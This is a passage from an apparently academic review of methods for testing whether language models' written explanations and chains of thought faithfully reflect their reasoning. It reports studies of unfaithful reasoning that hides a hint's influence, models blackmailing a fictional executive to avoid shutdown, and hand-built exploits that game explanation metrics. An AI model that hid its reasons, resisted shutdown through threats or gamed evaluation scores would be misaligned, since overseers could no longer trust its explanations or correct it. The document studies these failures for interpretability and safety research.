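Hint tests also start from a planted cause. A researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the researcher marks the reasoning as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint, and it flagged at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful for every combination of model and hint.

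They then tested the flagged reasoning in two other ways. Replacing it with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Making the model unlearn the reasoning steps, using Tutek and colleagues' method, changed at least half of the answers that Llama-3.2-3B could also give without reasoning. For Gemma-3-4B, the dots changed more answers and unlearning changed fewer. So the same reasoning could pass or fail depending on the test, and even the two ablation tests gave different results.

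To see how the hint reached the answer, they separated two effects on h, the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = h(hint in question, reasoning written without it) − h(no hint, reasoning written without it)

indirect effect = h(no hint, reasoning written with it) − h(no hint, reasoning written without it)

The professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. The hint therefore influenced answers through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

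In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced where a hint influences a model's reasoning. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that had led a 14-billion-parameter model to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish from each point 100 times. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without jumping at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A test that looks for one decisive step would miss such gradual influence.

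Zaman and Srivastava think these results support their view that such reasoning may only be incomplete. But passing an ablation test shows only that the answer depends on the text, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call causal faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Someone who wants to know about the professor needs explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text describes how the model decided.

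Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They had models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the hint, which was close to 90% for Gemma with the professor's hint. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would still have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, and a user usually sees only one.

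### Shared concepts inside the model

An ablation test can also remove concepts from the model's activations. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active when the model answered, treated these as concepts, and found which ones appeared in both runs. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

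The amount of overlap hardly predicted this fall. Of the questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A grader who checks only whether a model's reasoning and internal state involve the same concepts therefore learns little about what caused the answer.

On logic questions, removing the shared concepts lowered the answer's probability by an average of 0.64 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of random concepts that were active in only one run had almost no effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop. Keeping only the shared concepts fully restored the answer's probability on average, while keeping random sets of the same size restored 45% of it.

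Wang and colleagues treat a large fall as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. This evidence is indirect because both runs include the same question and would share many concepts whatever the reasoning contained. When the researchers picked the same number of concepts by strength alone, ignoring the reasoning run, the fall was slightly larger. They also found that some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

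### Explanations that mention everything

The easiest way to pass a hint test is to mention everything. Siegel and colleagues studied a related method, the Counterfactual Test, which inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the model's answer changes, its explanation should mention the new word. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B had to judge whether a text about a man sweeping the ground near a building implied that he was outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" moved the model from 99.8% sure that the text left this open to 94% sure that he was outdoors, but its explanation cited only the sweeping.

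A model that repeats the entire question as its explanation gets a perfect score on this test, because the explanation includes every word that mattered. But the explanation has no specificity, since it doesn't exclude any factor. The bank's model could do the same by writing that it had considered the applicant's income, debts, job, age and postcode.

A better score also counts false mentions, meaning inserted words that the explanation mentions although they changed nothing. One option is the correlation between mattering and being mentioned, which is zero on average for a model that mentions everything or picks words at random. Siegel and colleagues found that this measure favours short explanations when few insertions matter. On one question set, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words matter, and a model writes either brief or thorough explanations:

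| Explanations | Mention words that mattered | Mention words that didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 7 of 14 | 20 of 986 | 0.35 |
| Thorough | 13 of 14 | 200 of 986 | 0.21 |

The thorough explanations mention nearly every word that mattered, but only 13 of their 213 mentions are correct, compared with 7 of 27 for the brief ones. The brief version is therefore better for judging whether a mentioned factor mattered, while the thorough one is better for finding a hidden bias. If the researchers had inserted more words that mattered, the order of the correlations could have reversed without any change in the model's habits.

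Siegel and colleagues propose the F-AUROC score. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the rate of true mentions against the rate of false ones. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. Among the instruction-trained models they studied, larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. The score still depends only on whether a word appears, so "the postcode played no part" would count as mentioning the postcode.

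### Two routes to 408

Ablation tests have two structural problems, which a small invented case can show. Suppose a model can't multiply 17 by 24 without writing out its working. It writes two steps, each enough for the answer:

- Step A: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408.
- Step B: as a check, 24 × 20 = 480, minus 24 × 3 = 72, gives 408.

| Steps left in the text | Probability of answering 408 |
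|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.97 |
| B only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting either step alone leaves the answer at 408, so a test that counts changed answers scores both steps zero. Deleting both lowers the probability of that answer by 0.88. As in the firing squad example, either step is enough without the other. One remedy is to average each step's effect over the two orders of deletion. A step lowers the probability by 0.01 if deleted first and by 0.87 if deleted second, so each step scores 0.44.

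Redundancy of this kind seems to be normal. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, for more than 90% of steps, removing that step alone did not change the answer. This held for four models and at all five difficulty levels of a set of maths problems. Nikankin and colleagues also edited single steps, and they attribute the small effects to models recovering the answer from the other steps. Removing many steps at once, as in their main experiments, avoids this problem but requires searching through many possible sets of steps.

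The second problem is that ablation can damage the text. Suppose a researcher cuts the text off partway through step B, so that it ends "minus 24 × 3 = 7", and immediately asks the model for the answer. The model might output 473 because text that stops in the middle of a number was rare in its training data. Step B would then seem important, although deleting it cleanly causes a drop of only 0.01.

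In one experiment, Zaman and Srivastava told a model that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and it was 96% sure that he doesn't play baseball. When they cut its explanation off at "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 5%, although the fact about hurling was still in the prompt. Under the test, this counted as strong evidence of faithfulness. When they cut explanations at more sensible places, the gap between the two models' scores narrowed on three of the four kinds of question.

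Removing parts of the model can also do damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes what happened after researchers disabled selected components. Some models kept writing text that looked like reasoning but never reached "The answer is", and others mixed in numbers from the worked example in the prompt. In such cases, a changed answer may mean only that the model lost track of which question it was answering.

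### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling from just before a sentence, as Du and colleagues did with steps, avoids the hole in the text because the model writes the replacement itself. *Thought Anchors* (2025) counts only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original one, and defines

importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

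where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. In the toy case, though, a model that loses step B may simply write another check two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content stays away. They call the number of attempts a sentence's resilience, and measure importance only on continuations where the content never returns.

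They applied this to a fictional scenario in which models blackmail an executive named Kyle to avoid being shut down. Four reasoning models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences took one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003), although most readers would call them the reason for it. Sentences in which the models planned the threat mattered more. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown roughly equal importance for every type of sentence.

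Resampling also allows natural edits. Macar and colleagues tried to deter the blackmail by adding a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, or copied from other models or from the same model's reasoning in another context, had little effect on the final decision. The handwritten ones often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Unnatural text can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is, as well as more important. This casts some doubt on tests that plant a mistake, since a model that ignores a clumsy insertion might have followed an error of its own.

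Resampling takes a lot of compute, with 100 continuations per sentence in the blackmail study. Continuations in which an idea never returns may also be unusual in other ways. Macar and colleagues take their result as a sign that self-preservation doesn't drive the blackmail, but they removed only the sentences about self-preservation. A motive can shape a whole piece of reasoning without appearing in it, as the professor's hint did in their other experiment. Testing the motive itself would require changing the scenario so that nobody was threatening to shut the model down.

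## Testing the predictions an explanation makes

Most explanations, like the claim that self-preservation drove the blackmail, imply something about untested cases. A researcher can therefore show an observer an explanation, ask them to predict how the model will answer altered questions, and then put those questions to the model. An explanation's simulatability is how well an observer who has read it predicts the model's answers. This test applies Popper's idea of risky predictions, because the model's answers may contradict what the explanation implied.

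### Scoring the improvement

Observers can guess many answers without an explanation, so their accuracy alone says little about the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have the observer predict each answer twice. Both times the observer sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the altered question, but only the second time does the observer also see the explanation. They call their score Normalized Simulatability Gain:

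NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. The division adjusts for how much room there was to improve, so going from 80% to 86% accuracy scores 0.30, while going from 50% to 56% scores 0.12. The division also makes the score unstable when the observer is nearly always right without the explanation.

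Suppose an observer knows only that the bank's model refused one applicant, and correctly predicts 70 of its decisions on 100 altered applications. The three explanations of the refusal might then have these effects:

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall risk profile" | 70 | 0 |
| The postcode | 94 | 0.80 |
| Debt of 45% against a limit of 43% | 55 | −0.50 |

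A rubric applied to the text gave the postcode and debt explanations identical marks. Testing their predictions gives them opposite scores, because an observer who believes the invented debt explanation will wrongly expect approval whenever the debt falls. The vague explanation scores zero because the observer can't use it to predict decisions.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 altered questions

Earlier tests of this kind often inserted random words or planted misleading hints. Such hints mislead newer models less often, so these tests now have little to measure. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A typical question described a patient and asked whether they had heart disease. The altered question described another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features.

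They kept the changes small because predicting the answer to a very different question depends more on the observer's general knowledge than on the explanation. In an example they take from earlier work, a model compares weights to explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea is as heavy as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

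The study used 7,000 pairs of questions to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. On average, each model's explanations helped the observers, with an NSG between 11% and 37% and corresponding accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points.

The benefit varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no benefit or did harm. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the closed models.

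Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the explanations. If a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way, nobody can predict it perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

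### A principle that lasted for one question

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the same number of people would die either way and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle implied going straight again, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

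Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, which suggests it followed a rule it did not state. The researchers ran each question only once per model, so one reversal could be chance. Still, the stated principle was specific enough for a single altered question to contradict it, whereas "I weighed the ethical considerations carefully" would have been consistent with any answer.

Most of the misleading explanations did not seem to hide a social bias. In the income questions, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. But this result is averaged over many questions and could easily miss an effect as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion in loan decisions.

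### What another model could have said

An explanation might help an observer just by supplying sensible reasons for the answer, whether or not they were the model's own. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had a higher NSG for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, for example, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

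They attribute this advantage to self-knowledge that an outsider doesn't have. The figures also imply that an outsider could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. An NSG of 35% is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasons, since most of that score reflects reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. The remaining few points are better evidence, but they might come either from introspection or from training that shaped both how a model weighs a patient's age and how readily it writes about age.

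*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth (2026), reports a similar pattern. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
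|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential parts of the passage, reworded fluently by another model | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

The influential sentences and words were identified by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer changed. A blunt template stating which sentence mattered was far more useful than a fluent rewording.

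Chains of thought did best partly because they revealed facts about the passage. One included the fact that the passage never discusses an "Office of Eastern Medicine". From this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when that office was founded, but the same fact would have helped it predict any competent model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself.

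### More confident, and hardly more accurate

The choice of altered questions also affects the result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of altering yes-or-no questions. In three, language models wrote the altered questions freely. The other four followed fixed rules, such as swapping a key term (changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?") or changing "all birds" to "some birds".

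With a weaker AI judge as the observer, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average, and the gain was usually largest for swapped terms. With a stronger judge, the gain was 15 points, and changes such as "all" to "some" were among the most revealing. The judges could decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from their being more willing to answer.

People gained much less from the explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct predictions over 700 questions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer took it to imply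 that the model would call police work dangerous.

The AI judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on the questions the volunteers answered. A large gain for an AI observer therefore doesn't show that an explanation will help a person. The volunteers' confidence is also a reminder that when we ask users whether an explanation helped them, we measure its plausibility.

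### Investigating odd behaviour in real conversations

The questions in these studies came from datasets. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for strange behaviour in ordinary use and then experimented to find its causes. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
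2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Claude edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model does the counting by answering a fixed yes-or-no question about every answer.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support Claude's explanation, and the system discards the poorly supported ones.

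In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake. When Claude renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

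| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% |
| They become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The rest of the script is gone | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |

Claude concluded that Gemma relied on the names, which suggest the limits of a range, instead of working through the arithmetic. Several tests could have refuted this explanation. If the surrounding script had confused Gemma, removing it should have reduced the errors, but the error rate barely changed. The error rate also varied with how strongly the names suggested limits, and a rival explanation would have to account for that too.

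The system also found unfaithful reasoning that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When Claude moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 runs, although its popularity hadn't changed.

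### Labelling claims by experiment

Karvonen and colleagues judge claims against individual experiments rather than Claude's explanations, because many of the explanations probably omit a cause or get one partly wrong. Each claim takes the form "This edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points." They label the claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, label it false if the change was 15 or less, and drop the rest. With 30 answers per measurement, chance alone would rarely make a change of under 15 points look like one of over 50.

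The false claims are hard to spot because Claude thought each was promising enough to test. In the Gemma case, a true claim comes from renaming the parameters and a false one from removing the rest of the script.

The researchers then kept only the claims that had a concrete cause, an edit that changed one thing, and a result that held up when another agent repeated the experiment. This cut the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. Their main results also held on the unfiltered set.

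### Three tools that gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help predict its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features; an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations; or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose.

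The table shows the results for Gemma, with two other models also acting as observers. Each score is the chance that the observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the observer | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
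| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Even with more tool calls and better prompts, the tools did not help Opus.

The tools made predictions worse about as often as they improved them. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" although the user had not named one. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded from this that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and lowered its estimate for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

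The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. Opus found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

These tools have helped researchers find quirks that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in quirk shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt that the observer can already read. Their test also excluded tools that alter the model or its input, because using those would amount to running the experiment, so its results are not evidence against interventions.

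### Teaching a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each model saw about 40,000 examples. (They also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, with mixed results.)

Both models improved on new conversations and on a separate set of simulated safety tests. They also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, a task that was not in the training data. Before training, the smaller model said yes almost every time. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral conflict, it recognised 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and gave a false alarm in 9% of the others. On exam questions with hints, its false alarm rate was still 53%.

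On new claims, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been trained on them and saw only the conversation. To test whether the trained models were using inside information, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training had apparently taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which an outsider could learn just as well.

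### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that every model's self-explanations helped on average, but in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the untrained models' explanations helped none of the five observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible. A patient record lists only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones will usually cover whichever feature changes next. A long conversation contains hundreds of details, and the explanation may not mention the one that the edit changes.

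The selection of cases probably matters too. CHIVE searches for behaviour that surprises a capable reader, so the obvious explanation has often failed already. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions, where the obvious explanation is often right and any model can supply it. The two results are compatible if self-explanations are informative about routine answers but not strange ones. Self-explanations would then be of little use to safety researchers, who mostly need explanations of strange behaviour.

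The disagreement about self-knowledge may be smaller than it looks. An NSG advantage of 2 to 4 points corresponds to only about 1 percentage point of accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues compared their models on roughly 1,500 claims, too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

### Inputs that fit the explanation

Simulatability requires an observer and a set of altered questions. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) remove the observer and use the explanation to determine the questions. Their measure, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), builds on an older idea. According to *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), if a program classifies a photograph as savannah because it "contains a zebra", the program should classify every photograph with a zebra as savannah.

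For explanations in prose, it's harder to say which other inputs fit. Nguyen and colleagues ask the model itself. After the model has answered and explained, it reads only the explanation and writes new inputs that could have led to it. It then answers those too. The explanation is sufficient if

P(answer | original input) = average of P(answer | x′) over inputs x′ that fit the explanation

Suppose the bank's model writes ten applications to fit the explanation "Debt payments take up 45% of income, above the limit of 43%". All ten have high debts but come from various postcodes, and the model approves four of them. It had refused the original application every time, so the debt explanation leaves out something that affected the decision.

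This tests specificity through the model's behaviour rather than the explanation's wording. An explanation fails if it fits many inputs that get different answers, however precise it sounds. But the test can miss vague explanations. The second bank's model, which does apply the 43% rule, might explain a refusal by citing the "overall risk profile". If asked to invent applicants who fit that explanation, it would probably give them all very high debts and refuse them, so the explanation would pass.

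Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless an explanation fully determines the answer, it can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "contains a zebra" may be sufficient for safari photographs but not once someone adds zoo pictures. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the grader also reports where the inputs came from.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations were generally insufficient, and their SCSuff scores were largely unrelated to the model's size or accuracy. The researchers call the setting favourable because the model used its own interpretation of what the explanation implied. Where they could compare SCSuff with tests that alter a chosen part of the input, the results agreed. The highest and lowest scores were also predictable from the model's activations, so a developer might be able to spot an insufficient explanation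 without generating new inputs.

### Finding a state and explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, one of the tools that did not help in the CHIVE test, have prompted a dispute about what counts as explaining an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns the numbers in an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from those paragraphs. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the pairs eventually recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

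Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can allow accurate reconstruction without describing what the activation does. In their example, the first half of a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the first half to find the right activation. If someone replaced the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the reconstruction would get worse only to the extent that the new words led the second copy to produce different numbers, so the score doesn't measure whether the claim is true.

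Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", with matching changes such as "carrot" to "cheese", and reconstructed activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

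The researchers' other experiment is more persuasive, because adding "mouse" to a model's state might make it write "mouse" in any context. A hidden instruction told Opus that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation.

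Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words changed the model's behaviour, but argue that this shows only that the words pick out a state with a causal role. That state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and each would respond to the steering in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its answers, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description of the same state.

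They are right about the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. They also didn't present the score as proof, and they advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other means. Anthropic was less careful in its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which it subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

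The tool's explanations are hardest to check where they would be most useful. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the tool's descriptions mention testing more often when a scenario is artificial, and less often after they make the scenario more realistic. As Šekrst and Geld reply, a state that merely responded to the artificiality of prompts would produce the same pattern.

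The value of the descriptions as a source of hypotheses is also uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models summaries of the behaviour in four of the original case studies, without the cause. In every case, the cause the tool had found was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the summaries knew the causes, which may have helped the models guess them.

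Šekrst and Geld propose a test for each claim about what a state does. The researcher edits the claim and reconstructs the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the claim implies. The claim would then have to predict the model's behavior, as a self-explanation does in a simulatability test.

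### Who chooses the questions, and what the observer knows

A bank that picked its own altered questions could vary applicants' debts but never their postcodes. If debt had a small effect on the decisions, the invented explanation might earn a positive score. Mayne and colleagues leave the choice of questions open in their definition, and say that the validity of any evaluation depends on that choice. Drawing questions from real records keeps them realistic but limits them to features that were recorded. An auditor would do better to include some questions that neither the model nor its developer could anticipate.

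Most of these tests also use short answers that a computer can compare with predictions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the approach to tasks where the model writes freely, but Mayne and colleagues still consider testing explanations on such tasks an open problem. It's much harder to judge whether an observer has correctly predicted a summary or a piece of advice than a diagnosis of heart disease.

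The score depends on the observer's knowledge as well as the questions. If an engineer already suspects that the model uses the postcode, an explanation that mentions it may not improve her predictions, so a perfectly faithful explanation can score zero. An observer who knows little about lending may predict better after reading any competent remark about debt. Comparing a model's own explanation with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did, separates some of this general help from information about the model itself.

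Anyone who can ask the model the altered question doesn't need to predict its answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their test as a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The models in these studies also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would still help predict the behaviour of a model trying to hide its reasons.

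## What happens when models are trained toward these scores

Researchers computed most of the scores described so far on models that had not been trained to raise them. Developers will probably want to train on the scores they find useful, but a score may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. With explanations, the worry is gaming, or raising a score without improving the quality it should measure.

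### Higher scores for the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, gamed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two scores that DeYoung and colleagues had proposed for highlighted words. Both scores depend on how confident a model is when it sees a fragment, which is either the text without its highlighted words or the highlighted words alone. Because fragments are easy to tell apart from complete texts, Hsia and colleagues trained a second program, a case detector, to recognise the kind of input and placed it in front of the model.

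The detector passes complete film reviews to the original model, so the prediction and the highlights stay the same. The system reports zero confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words are missing, and full confidence when it receives only the highlights. Suppose the original model is 70% sure that a review is positive, and still 40% sure without the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness score is 0.30 without the detector and 0.70 with it.

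On real film reviews, using the detector raised the comprehensiveness of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, higher than the 0.38 scored by the best method without it. Sufficiency rose less, because the model was already confident when given only the highlights.

The metric allows this because half of its measurement comes from text fragments that the model never receives in ordinary use, and the formula doesn't require the model to treat fragments and complete texts alike. Hsia and colleagues built their exploit by hand, so it doesn't show that training would produce the same behavior. But a model trained to raise its comprehensiveness could do so in the same way, by becoming less confident about anything that looks like a fragment.

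One proposed repair uses a separate evaluator model, trained on texts with random words missing so that it can handle fragments. The evaluator predicts the correct label from the highlights alone. This is meant to catch systems whose highlights are a code, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues defeated the check by highlighting the ten words in each review most typical of the label the model had already predicted. The evaluator was then right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the model's own 92.5% to pass. The highlights would have looked sensible to a reader, but they contained no information about how the model had made its prediction.

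A score can also lose its meaning without anyone cheating. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied ten systems from the public HotpotQA leaderboard, which ranks systems by how closely their answers and the sentences they select as support match what people had marked as correct. They had crowdworkers rate the systems, and the correlation between these new ratings and the ranking score fell over time, from moderate to low or even negative. Each time window contained only a few of the ten systems, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The ratings also measured how helpful the explanations seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

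### Training toward one test and checking the others

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models toward scores from the ablation tests. In their framework, FaithMATE, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them all with one test. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and score the trained model on the other tests.

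The experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The tests included the unlearning test from Tutek and colleagues and the four from Lanham and colleagues, which cut the reasoning short, plant a mistake in it, paraphrase it or replace it with dots.

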